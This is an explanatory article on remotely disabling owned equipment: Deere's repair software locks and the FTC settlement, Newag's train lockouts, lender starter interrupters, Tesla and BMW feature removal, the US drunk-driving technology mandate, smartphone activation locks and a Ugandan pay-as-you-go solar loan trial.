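Unlike Crypto AG's customers, who did not know about the weakness in their machines, American farmers have known for years that they cannot finish some repairs on a John Deere tractor without the company's software. They have campaigned for more than a decade to get it. The software lock they object to differs from a kill switch in the usual sense because the tractor stops when something breaks, and then only Deere's dealers can get it working again.

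### How the lock works

A large modern tractor contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which read sensors and run parts of the machine such as the engine. When a reading falls outside the expected range, the unit records a fault code, and for some faults it also limits the engine. The best-known of these are exhaust faults. Most large diesel engines spray a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers program the engine to lose power if that system fails, because American emissions rules require it. Farmers call this "limp mode".

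Replacement control units, and some sensors and valves, will not work until a technician installs software that matches the part to the machine, a step called parts pairing. The most detailed public account of these limits comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, brought against Deere. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Deere offered two versions of its repair program. Technicians at dealerships could use one to clear fault codes, calibrate control units, install software and search a library of fixes for known problems. The other, for farmers and independent mechanics, cost $3,160 for the first year and could not install the software. Deere's own sales announcement, *Enhancing Self-Repair Tools*, listed software updates and the library of fixes among the features this version lacked. Bosch and others sold rival tools,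 but these could not match the dealers' version without information that Deere withheld.

This is hold-up applied to repairs. A large tractor costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can last 20 years, so a farmer will not replace it over one expensive repair. The FTC argued that farmers had no way to protect themselves by comparing lifetime repair costs before choosing a brand. Deere said it kept no list of the fault codes that required a dealer, and that making one would take its engineers 16 hours for each model.

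### A breakdown at harvest

Suppose that in October 2024 an exhaust sensor fails on a combine harvester while 500 acres of maize are still standing. The engine loses power and the display shows a code, probably without a message to contact a dealer. The FTC counted 2,958 codes, across 14 families of equipment, that only a dealer could resolve, and just 185 of them came with such a message. So the farmer may pay a local mechanic to fit a new sensor before learning that it must also be paired with the machine.

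Deere dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour that year, according to the complaint, and usually billed for the technician's driving time. If the dealer charges $180 an hour and the technician drives for an hour each way and works for two hours, the visit costs $720 before parts and mileage. The local mechanic would almost certainly have charged less per hour but could not have finished the job.

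Waiting for the technician can cost far more than the visit. If the maize yields 180 bushels an acre and sells for $4 a bushel, the standing crop is worth $360,000. A storm that ruins 2 percent of it while the combine is idle costs the farmer $7,200, ten times the technician's bill. In dry weather, the same wait might cost almost nothing. Losses that vary this much are hard to estimate nationally. U.S. PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, calculated in 2023 that repair restrictions cost American farmers $3 billion a year in downtime, based on a survey of only 53 farmers.

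### Emissions, safety and theft

Deere and its allies argued that wider access would let owners switch off pollution controls or raise an engine's power beyond what its designers intended. The FTC replied that the dealers' tool installs finished software from Deere and does not let technicians alter it. It also quoted a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The agency naturally chose the most damaging quotations, and Deere settled without admitting anything. But the FTC's technical reply is good, because removing pollution controls requires altered software, which Deere does not give its dealers either.

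Unofficial repair software was already in circulation. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Drive, a motoring site, which noted that farmers had resorted to hacking their own equipment to get it running again. Deere's restrictions may have increased demand for such software by leaving honest owners without a legal tool. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since moved towards the farmers' position on emissions faults, and in August 2025 it urged manufacturers to reprogram engines so that they lose power less abruptly.

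The safety argument is that a badly calibrated machine could injure its driver or someone on the road. The same is true of cars, which independent garages repair with the makers' diagnostic tools. The FTC added that Deere already enabled owners to make such repairs in other countries.

Deere also called the suit baseless and said it could not monopolise repair services it did not directly provide (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Associated Press). Deere still profits from dealer repairs, because dealers almost always fit Deere parts. One of its executives wrote that when a machine is in the shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine".

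Theft is a more serious objection. In 2018 manufacturers' trade associations promised owners more repair information, but excluded resetting immobilisers, which stop a thief from starting an engine. A tool that resets immobilisers is useful to thieves, but a dealer's employee can steal or misuse it too, and a supplier can check that the person asking for a reset owns the machine. Deere's eventual settlement with the FTC requires it to let owners and independent mechanics reset locks and immobilisers for repairs, through software that confirms who they are and which machines they may work on.

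### The campaign and its results

American copyright law was an early obstacle to repair. Since 1998, it has forbidden people to break a digital lock on software, even in a machine they own. Deere told the US Copyright Office in 2015 that a tractor's buyer had only an implied licence to use its software. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions, nevertheless allowed owners to break such locks for repairs, and in 2018 extended the exception to mechanics working for them. The exception must be renewed every three years and currently runs until October 2027. But the law still forbids anyone to sell a tool for breaking the locks, and few farmers can write their own.

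In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm lobby. iFixit, which sells repair parts and campaigns for repair laws, reports in *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair* that Deere promised farmers and independent shops the manuals and diagnostic software its dealers used. In return, the federation would encourage its state branches not to support repair laws. The FTC later said that Deere claimed the weaker tool it offered owners was enough to keep its promise. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* notes that such memorandums had few or no means of enforcement.

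Colorado passed a right-to-repair law anyway that April, the first in any state to cover farm equipment. Since January 2024, manufacturers have had to offer owners and independent shops there the parts, software, tools and manuals that dealers receive. The law does not allow anyone to disable safety or emissions controls.

The FTC sued Deere in January 2025, at first with two states and later with five. In *Deere & Company Responds to Complaint from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the company objected that the suit came "on the eve of a change in Administration". Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, had voted against suing, partly because it disrupted settlement talks. He continued the case as chairman, and the two sides settled on 8 July 2026.

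The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) lasts ten years. It requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to the dealers', at a fair price judged partly by what dealers pay. The tools let them pair parts and bring a machine out of limp mode after a repair. Deere must also share any new repair tool once more than half its American dealerships have it. Most functions were due immediately, but Deere has until 31 December 2026 to let people reprogram machines without an internet connection, which matters on farms with poor coverage. A few models have engines made by another company, which must approve some functions first.

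The settlement becomes a binding court order when Judge Iain Johnston signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, the order does not cover construction and forestry machines, and Deere faces a separate suit over those.

Farmers had also brought their own class action, which Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle for $99 million. The judge has preliminarily approved the settlement. The deadline for objections was 4 December, farmers can claim until 31 December, and the final hearing is on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, is among the objectors.

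After legal fees, the settlement pays about $395 to each of roughly 200,000 farmers. Willie Cade, a repair campaigner quoted by 404 Media, said this was less than the price of one dealer visit. A court document quoted by The Drive gives a more favorable picture, estimating that farmers will recover 26 to 53 percent of what dealers overcharged them. If that is right, the average overcharge was only about $900 to $1,900 per farmer over eight years. That average includes people who paid for one small repair and leaves out crops lost while waiting for repairs, which may be the larger harm.

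By the time it settled, Deere had replaced its old tool for owners with PRO Service. Construction Equipment's *Deere Answers Call for Self Repair* (2025) reported that PRO Service started at $195 per machine and could install software on replacement parts. A year later it had about a thousand daily users, according to a WIRED article that Tsai quotes, while American farms have about 1.8 million Deere machines. Daily use would be low in any case because most machines are not broken on a given day, but WIRED also found that many customers had not heard of the service.

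Owners still rent the tool from Deere and need the company's permission to log in. The order requires Deere to keep offering the tool, but only in the United States and only for ten years.

### The harvesters from Melitopol

Many people applauded when the stolen harvesters would not start in Chechnya in 2022. Cory Doctorow, a writer who supports the right to repair, warned that anyone who could disable a looter's machine could also disable a farmer's, whether that was the manufacturer, a government or a hacker.

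Repair laws do little about this danger because they help farmers fix broken machines, while a remote command can stop a working one. The FTC's settlement lets an owner reset an electronic lock to diagnose, maintain or repair the machine, but it does not stop Deere from sending a command or require the company to remove the function. It also would not help a farmer abroad if Washington ordered Deere to cut off the farmer's country.

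Fear of losing customers may restrain Deere but not an intruder. The timing of an attack would matter as much as its length. Farmers could cope with a week's shutdown in January, but many could lose part of their crop if it came at harvest.

### The Newag trains

Deere openly restricted its repair tools, whereas the Polish train maker Newag denies creating the lock in its trains or having one in its source code.

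In 2022, several of Newag's Impuls trains stopped working after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. RAILTARGET, a rail news site, reported that more than half of the affected fleet was out of service, so the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacement trains. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zlotys a day. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

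The researchers concluded that someone had deliberately programmed the software to immobilise a train under certain conditions. Woźniak's *Newag admits*, first published by the Polish news site OKO.press, describes several of these conditions. Some trains would lock after standing within areas that included independent workshops. Another condition was standing still for more than 21 days, as a train might during a major overhaul. One train locked on 21 November and 21 December each year, and the first date matched an independent overhaul planned for November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

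Newag suggested that competitors or the researchers themselves had tampered with the software. In its lawsuit, however, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. If that is true, they cannot have added the lock, and Newag has not explained who did. Woźniak thinks Newag conceded this for legal reasons. The EU's highest court has ruled that a program's lawful buyer may decompile it (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors, and Newag argues that the researchers had no right to decompile its program because they corrected no error. Woźniak sides with the researchers, but he quotes the suit directly.

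In July 2024 Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw, alleging defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It demanded almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. The copyright trial opened that August, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. *Hacked Polish Trains* (Railway News, 2025) still treated the matter as a legal dispute in March 2025.

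Polish buyers still order trains from Newag. In January 2026 the region of Lesser Poland ordered seven more Impuls trains for 382.6 million zlotys, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). The trains are 45WEs, a model also named in Newag's lawsuit. The order falls under an agreement the region signed in September 2024, nine months after the researchers' findings became public.

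PKP Intercity, the national long-distance operator, has ordered 35 trains of another type from Newag for more than 2.7 billion zlotys, according to PAP's *Newag inks PLN 2.7 bln contract with PKP Intercity*. The price includes ten years of maintenance by Newag. An operator that leaves maintenance to the manufacturer has little to fear from a lock aimed at rival workshops, but it also gives up the chance to hire a cheaper workshop during those years.

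## Cars that lenders and makers can disable

An American with a poor credit record may have to agree in writing to a starter interrupter before getting a car loan. This device lets the lender disable the car if the borrower misses a payment. The borrower knows about the lock in advance, whereas Polish railways learned of the locks in their trains only after the trains had stopped.

### Starter interrupters

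The device is a small box under the dashboard, wired into the circuit that starts the engine. When the lender sends a wireless command, the box breaks the circuit and the car will not start. An engine already running should keep running. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) explains that some devices also contain GPS, so the lender can find the car and repossess it. Lenders increasingly made the device a condition of subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records at high interest rates. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million vehicles had one.

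Lenders argue that the device lets them approve more borrowers. Suppose that 30 of every 100 borrowers default and each default costs the lender $3,000. The lender must recover an average of $900 from every loan. If the threat of a shutdown cuts defaults to 20, the average falls to $600, and the lender can charge less or accept an applicant it would have refused. The trade press added that a disabled car is easier for the borrower to get back than a repossessed one. Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) said critics misunderstood the devices, and complained that other publications had repeated one woman's allegation of a shutdown in traffic until people took it as fact.

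Atta-Krah objected that an interrupter is no evidence that a borrower can afford the loan. *Pump the Brakes*, a California Law Review article, found that subprime lenders often set their prices so that the down payment and fees alone bring a profit, even if the borrower defaults within a year. Such a lender would probably make the loan even without the device, and could keep any money the device saved. The best test of whether lockouts widen access to credit comes from solar loans in Uganda.

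The harms are better documented. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued USASF Servicing, which collected loan payments for a chain of used-car dealers in the south-eastern United States. According to the bureau's complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), as soon as a borrower missed one payment, the company made the car beep for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. It did this for four days, and on the fifth it disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay.

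USASF admitted that it had wrongly disabled vehicles at least 7,500 times since 2016, and had wrongly sounded the warning more than 71,000 times. It blamed programming errors, other system faults and staff mistakes. At least 5,200 times, it disabled a car when the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. Another 1,500 times, it disabled a car after telling the borrower that it would not.

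USASF also repossessed cars, but normally only after 60 days, perhaps because an agent has to fetch the car. It admitted to 78 wrongful repossessions, about one for every 96 times it wrongly disabled a car. Part of that gap must be because it disabled more cars than it repossessed. Still, a lender that can disable a car at almost no cost will do so sooner, and with less checking, than it would repossess one.

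USASF went bankrupt and never answered the suit, so a judge found it liable by default in August 2024 and the evidence was never tested at trial. That November the court awarded a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million in relief for consumers, which also covered four other practices such as double billing, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Belles reports in *Under the Hood* that the bureau's examiners criticised other auto lenders for unfairly using devices that interfered with driving. On privacy, EPIC's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* asked the bureau to act against a lender and the device maker PassTime for using interrupters to monitor where borrowers went.

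### The Austin attack

In early 2010, some customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, began to find that their cars would not start. Others woke to horns they could silence only by disconnecting the battery. The dealership at first thought the cars had mechanical faults, Wired reported that March.

The police traced the commands to Omar Ramirez-Lopez, a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. His account on the interrupter website had been closed, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's. He looked up particular customers at first, then found the full list of about 1,100 and worked through it in alphabetical order. The commands affected more than 100 cars before the dealership reset its employees' passwords.

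One employee's login reached every car, so he did not have to break any encryption or find a flaw in the device, and drivers could not protect themselves by paying on time.

### What American law allows

No federal statute specifically addresses starter interrupters. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, lets a lender repossess a car after a default without going to court, as long as the lender does not breach the peace. The same section lets a lender make "equipment" unusable where it stands, but the code defines equipment to exclude consumer goods such as a family car. Lenders can use the devices in many states, but they therefore rely mainly on the borrower's signed consent.

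Some states set conditions on the use of these devices. California requires dealers that lend to their own customers to disclose the device in writing at the sale. They must warn the buyer five or ten days before disabling the car, depending on how often payments are due, and again at least 48 hours before. In an emergency the buyer must be able to start a disabled car for at least 24 hours. Notice gives a borrower time to correct a mistake, but the correction helps only if the lender then updates its records, which USASF often failed to do.

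The CFPB relied on a general ban on unfair practices, so borrowers' federal protection depends on how actively the bureau enforces that ban. By July 2025 the bureau had permanently dropped 22 of the enforcement cases pending when President Trump returned to office, according to *Dismissed/Terminated CFPB Enforcement Actions* (2025), a memo from the Consumer Federation of America, a campaigning group that opposed the change in enforcement.

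### Features removed or rented after sale

Carmakers can remotely change even cars that are fully paid for, whereas a borrower with an interrupter still owes money on the car. In December 2019 a man whom the motoring site Jalopnik called Alec bought a used Tesla Model S from a dealer, who had bought it at a Tesla auction. The listing included two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which together cost $8,000 when the car was new. Tesla had meanwhile checked the car's software remotely, decided that nobody had paid for the packages, and removed them.

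Tesla told Alec that he could buy the features again. After Jalopnik published the story in February 2020, the company restored them and called the affair a miscommunication. If an earlier owner did receive the features by mistake, Tesla had a claim to payment from somebody, but Alec had relied on a description of a car that Tesla itself had sold.

A similar dispute followed in 2022. Tesla had replaced the battery of an older Model S with a larger one and let the car use its full capacity. After the car had been sold twice, Tesla noticed the mismatch and cut the third owner's range by about 80 miles. According to Jason Hughes, an independent Tesla specialist, the company asked for $4,500 to restore the range. It backed down after his account spread online. Tesla has also used the same control to help owners, temporarily unlocking extra battery capacity for those fleeing Florida during Hurricane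 Irma in 2017.

Tesla gave way in both disputes after publicity, without a court order or a change in the law. Publicity gives some protection to an owner whose story interests journalists, but it does little for used-car buyers in general, who cannot tell from looking at a car which functions will still work after the sale.

BMW met resistance even though it disclosed its terms in advance. In 2022 buyers in several countries, including Britain and South Korea, could pay about $18 a month to unlock heating elements already installed in their seats. BMW reasoned that the first owner could try the feature for a winter and a later owner could add it.

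In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's board member for sales, told Autocar that the company had stopped offering heated seats by subscription. He said customers had rejected the idea because they felt they were paying twice. Nota insisted that they were not, and he may have been right, since a buyer who declined the option had not paid its full price. But owners judged the offer by what was physically in the car. BMW kept selling driver-assistance and parking functions by subscription, which suggests it had concluded that people would rent software more readily than a seat heater.

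Nota gave no sales figures, and the surveys measure intentions, not purchases. Cox Automotive, which serves car dealers, asked 217 people who planned to buy a new car whether they would pay a monthly or annual fee to unlock a feature, and three quarters said no. In a much larger international survey in 2025, S&P Global Mobility found that 68 percent would pay for connected services, down from 86 percent a year earlier. The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap. A connected service, such as live traffic data, costs the company money every month, while a heated seat costs it nothing more after the car leaves the factory.

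### The "kill switch" law of 2021

The largest American dispute over disabling cars concerns drunk-driving prevention systems, which no carmaker yet sells. Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require them in new passenger cars. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a system must detect impaired driving, a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both. It must do this passively, without the driver blowing into a tube, and must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

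The definition does not mention a remote command, a network connection or police access. Jeffrey Michael, a Johns Hopkins University researcher, told PolitiFact that the technology would sit inside the car and could not be controlled from outside. By his description, it is an automatic lockout that neither the carmaker nor the government could trigger at will.

Many Americans have heard that the government will be able to shut off their cars. Motor1 reported in June 2026 on a video, with 2 million views, in which two mechanics discussed whether this would happen. Social media posts urged people to buy a car before the 2027 models arrived. Consumer Reports responded in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) that those models would have no mandatory system of this kind and that a government-controlled switch did not exist. The motoring press did not always help correct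 the claims. Kelley Blue Book wrote in *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline* that the law should take effect in late 2026 or early 2027.

*Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) concedes that the fear has some basis. General Motors can already slow a stolen car to idle or disable its ignition through OnStar, its connected service. Pickup Truck Talk's *New 2027 Vehicles Coming With Mandatory Kill Switches?* notes that the owner pays for this service and must permit the police to use it. Carmakers have also sold customers' driving data without their knowledge, and some of those drivers then paid more for insurance. The 2021 law does not require a connection, but its definition does not forbid one, so the doubts about remote updates to Oslo's Yutong buses apply here too.

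Justin Brookman, who directs privacy policy at Consumer Reports, wants the sensors to work only within the car and send nothing to the maker. He fears that people will otherwise avoid cars with the technology or find ways to defeat it.

The practical obstacle is the number of errors such a system would make. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and about 127 million involve a drunk driver. A system that judged 999 of every 1,000 trips correctly, whether the driver was drunk or sober, would stop nearly all of the drunk drivers. It would also stop sober drivers about 227 million times a year, so almost two in three of its stops would be mistakes. NHTSA's own estimate is lower, at millions to tens of millions of errors a year, including both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed, but the agency knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9 percent accuracy.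 A false alarm would do little harm if it cleared in seconds, but it could strand someone if it lasted all night. If the system detects a drunk driver only after the car is moving, stopping the car in its lane may cause a crash.

Supporters point to the 12,429 people who died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal limit. The *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an insurance-industry institute's estimate that the technology would save more than 10,100 lives a year. That is about four fifths of the 2023 deaths, so the system would have to detect nearly every impaired driver. The benefit would also come slowly, because older cars without the system would stay on the road for many years.

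Congress has so far kept the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking money for it, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. Opponents of the technology cited privacy and due process. In May Scott Perry, a Republican from Pennsylvania, proposed repeal as an amendment to a highway bill and lost 27 to 37 in committee, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. Some members may have voted no because a different committee has authority over the subject.

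Opponents did better in June. The House Appropriations Committee approved a transport funding bill that included a ban on spending money to develop the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported. Perry planned to try again when the highway bill reached the full House, but Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that this would not happen until after the August recess. Perry was also promoting a separate No Kill Switches in Cars Act that month, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

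NHTSA missed its original deadline of November 2024. Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, that the agency had still issued no rule by late October 2026. The law allows an extension to 15 November 2027 and gives carmakers at least two years to comply once the agency issues a rule, so no car will have to carry the system before the end of 2028.

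## Remote locks that buyers accept: phones and pay-as-you-go solar

Many Americans dislike the idea of a car with a system that could stop it from starting. Yet in 2013 and 2014, police and prosecutors demanded that every new smartphone include a lock that could make it useless, and most of the organised opposition came from phone companies and business groups rather than phone buyers.

### How an activation lock works

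Apple added its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Setting up an iPhone with an Apple account normally turns on Find My, a phone-finding feature, and that turns on the lock, as Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices* explains. Apple's activation servers store the link between the account and the phone. A thief who erases the phone has to set it up again, and during set-up the phone contacts Apple to check for a lock. If there is one, set-up cannot continue without the owner's password.

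The owner turns the lock on by enabling Find My and off by removing the phone from the account. But Apple runs the server and could presumably refuse to activate a phone for reasons of its own, so the owner controls the lock only as long as Apple follows the owner's instructions.

### The campaign for a kill switch

Thieves targeted an estimated 1.6 million Americans for their smartphones in 2012, and more than half of San Francisco's robberies that year involved a mobile device, according to *SB 962* (2014), a briefing for California's senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. American carriers already shared a database of stolen phones and refused to connect any phone listed in it. But this worked only if victims reported the theft, and a thief could still sell the phone in a country whose carriers did not use the database.

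George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, wanted the phone itself to stop working. In 2013 they launched a campaign called Secure Our Smartphones, which London's mayor joined that August (Mayor of London, *Boris Johnson Joins International "Secure Our Smartphones" Initiative*, 2013).

Collins (2013), in *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones*, reported that five American carriers turned down Samsung's proposal to sell its phones with anti-theft software already installed. Their trade group, CTIA, argued that hackers could exploit a permanent kill switch. TahawulTech describes a scenario in which the shutdown command is a text message in a format known to every operator. An attacker could disable whole groups of phones by sending it to one number after another, much as a former employee of a Texas dealership had worked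 through a list of customers' cars. This objection was serious for a permanent switch but weaker for Apple's lock, which the owner can reverse.

Gascón suspected that the carriers were protecting their income from theft insurance, according to TechRadar's *US carriers reportedly rejected anti-theft 'kill switch' in Samsung phones*. He may have been right, but hackers would still have been a danger.

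Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed writing one technical solution into law, because technology changes faster than legislation. It also complained that California's bill was "not explicit about who can activate" the switch, according to CalWatchdog's *Cell kill-switch bill moves ahead* (2014). The group had become concerned after BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut off wireless service during protests in 2011. Common Dreams' *California kill switch bill could be used to disrupt protests* (2014) warned that police might use the new switch in the same way. In a memo described by the Consumer Federation of California, CTIA warned that violent partners could lock their victims' phones.

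### What Minnesota and California required

Minnesota passed the first law in May 2014, requiring smartphones made from July 2015 to come with free anti-theft software or be able to download it. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) noted that a critic at The Verge called the law toothless because it did not require a kill switch. The act, Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, also made stolen phones harder to sell by requiring used-phone dealers to record each seller's identity, keep the record for three years and pay by cheque or electronic transfer.

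California's law, passed that August, was much more specific, and several of its terms answer the objections to the bill. Under California's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017), a new phone must prompt its owner to turn on the lock during set-up. The owner must be able to reverse the lock, but a factory reset must not remove it. Only the owner, or someone the owner chooses, may turn the feature off, and may do so at any time. A locked phone must still be able to call 911. A government agency that wants to use the lock to interrupt service must follow a separate state law on cutting off communications, though EFF objected that this law gave the police a legal way to do so.

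Apple, Google, Samsung and Verizon eventually dropped their opposition, according to eWeek's *Smartphones to Get Kill Switches in California to Deter Theft*. By then the law would require little change from them, because Apple already had a lock, and Google and Microsoft had promised in June to put one in their next operating systems, according to Claims Journal's *iPhone ‘Kill Switch’ Cuts Thefts According to Crime Data* (2014).

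### Thefts before and after

Thefts and robberies of iPhones fell 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York between 2013 and 2014, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015). In London, thefts of smartphones from people carrying them fell 40 percent in a year. Prosecutors called these declines proof that the kill switch worked.

But robberies and thefts of all kinds in San Francisco fell 22 percent over the same period. If iPhone thefts had only followed that trend, every 100 would have fallen to 78. They fell to 60, which is 23 percent below the trend. The lock's effect could be somewhat larger, because the 22 percent drop includes the drop in iPhone thefts.

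Comparing brands also suggests that the lock had an effect. Early figures from San Francisco showed thefts of Apple devices down 38 percent and thefts of Samsung devices up 12 percent, though Elmer-DeWitt (2014) noted in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple* that thieves still took far more Apple devices. Some thieves may have switched to phones without a lock, which would mean that some of the thefts iPhone owners avoided happened to other people instead. Samsung thefts could also have risen because more people were carrying Samsung phones. The Behavioural Insights Team compared the risk of theft for different handsets in London from August 2012 to January 2014 and concluded that makers' security features had reduced thefts, but its data covered only the first few months of Apple's lock.

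Results elsewhere were weaker. iPhone thefts fell 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose 32 percent in Seattle, according to police data in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. Consumer Reports (2015) found fewer thefts in its national survey than the year before, but warned that a change in its methods might explain some of the drop. The lock probably deterred thieves, but by less than the most often quoted figures suggest.

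Apple's lock did not end phone theft. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, more than ten years after Apple introduced it. Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* gives 71,867 for 2025 and 39,793 for the first eight months of 2026, 19 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Ordinary policing may explain much of the decline. Police arrested more than 700 people in one month of 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The police also credit Apple, with which they share data on whether stolen phones reconnect to a network, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).

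### Locked second-hand phones and spare parts

Gascón suggested that thieves still took locked iPhones because they could sell the phones for parts or to people who thought they could defeat the lock. A maker could shrink the parts market by programming each phone to reject a screen or battery taken from another, but that resembles the parts pairing that American farmers fought in Deere's tractors.

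The lock can also shut out honest buyers, because it blocks everyone but the original owner, whether or not the phone was stolen. Apple's *Find My iPhone Activation Lock* advises people not to take a used phone until the seller has removed it from the old account. A buyer who skips this step needs the previous owner's help, and an owner who has forgotten the password may be unable to give it.

### Pay-as-you-go solar

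In much of rural Africa, people without grid electricity buy a solar panel and battery on credit, and the battery stops supplying power if they miss a payment. Fenix International, then the largest supplier of such systems in Uganda, mostly sold a 10-watt model that could run lamps and a radio and charge phones. The customer paid a deposit of $5 to $10 and then small instalments from a phone, using mobile money. With many such systems, each payment produces an expiring key, a code that the customer types into the battery unit to make it work for the number of days paid for.

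A lender that repossesses a car can sell it, but a lender that locks a battery recovers nothing. In Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, the lock works only by giving the borrower a reason to pay. Suppose a household values its electricity at v, the payment is p, and the lock takes away a fraction λ of the electricity's value. In their model, a household that has the money pays when

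λv ≥ p.

If a day's light is worth 4,000 shillings to a household and the instalment is 3,000, a complete lock (λ = 1) would cost the household 4,000, so the household pays. A lock that removed only half the value would cost it 2,000, so it would keep its money and accept less light. But a household with no money cannot pay in either case, and the complete lock hurts it more. The economists conclude that a partial or temporary lock may be best for society. Ford has applied for a patent on a partial lock for cars, which would turn off the air conditioning or stereo when a borrower fell behind on payments.

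### The trial in Uganda

Sellers of starter interrupters claim that a lock lets lenders serve people they would otherwise refuse. Gertler and colleagues tested part of that claim with Fenix customers who had already paid off their solar systems. Fenix offered these customers cash loans for school fees if they agreed to let it lock their systems again should they fail to repay.

In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 customers and randomly assigned the 3,300 who said they were interested to four groups. Fenix offered the first group a loan secured by the lock and the second the same loan without a lock. It offered the third group the secured loan, but then told those who accepted that it would not lock their systems. The fourth group received no offer.

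Comparisons with the third group separate two effects. Its members had accepted the lock but were not subject to it, so any difference in repayment between them and the first group comes from the threat of losing light, while any difference between them and the second group comes from who was willing to accept a lock.

After 200 days, 66 percent of the secured loans had been repaid in full, compared with 47 percent of the unsecured ones. The threat of losing light accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement. Differences in who borrowed accounted for the rest, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Every borrower received the same text messages, so reminders do not explain the result.

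The lender's return rose by 3.2 percentage points a month, or 38 points a year. Gertler and colleagues reported a gain of 49 points a year in the later journal version. The secured loans in the trial still lost 3.7 percent a month, compared with 6.9 percent for the unsecured ones. Fenix had relaxed its usual standards for the experiment and lent larger sums. Its ordinary school-fee loans, which also used the lock but went only to customers with good records, earned 5.1 percent a month. A lock therefore makes lending to poor households less risky, but the lender still has to choose its borrowers carefully.

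Households used the loans much as Fenix had intended. For a family with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised the share of children enrolled in school from 88 to 91 percent and spending on each child's schooling by about a quarter. Families' assets, total debts and ability to cope with financial shocks did not change significantly. The benefits were similar with and without the lock, so they came from the money. Without the lock, however, no commercial lender would keep making the loans, and the researchers had to compensate Fenix for its extra losses on the unsecured loans. CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial services for poor people, helped design the loans and supported the study, according to NextBillion's *In Uganda, Solar Home Systems Help Students Stay in School*.

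### One loan with and without the lock

A borrower in the trial paid Fenix a deposit of 50,000 Ugandan shillings (about $13) and received 300,000, so Fenix advanced a net 250,000. After seven free days of light, the borrower owed 100 daily payments of 3,000, a total of 300,000. If the borrower made every payment, Fenix would earn 50,000 before its running costs. It had to collect about 83 percent of the payments to recover the 250,000.

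Without the lock, borrowers repaid an average of 62 percent. On a single loan that is 186,000 shillings, and Fenix loses 64,000. With the lock, they repaid 73 percent, or 219,000 shillings, and the loss falls to 31,000. The lock therefore saves Fenix about 33,000 shillings per loan, but Fenix still loses money.

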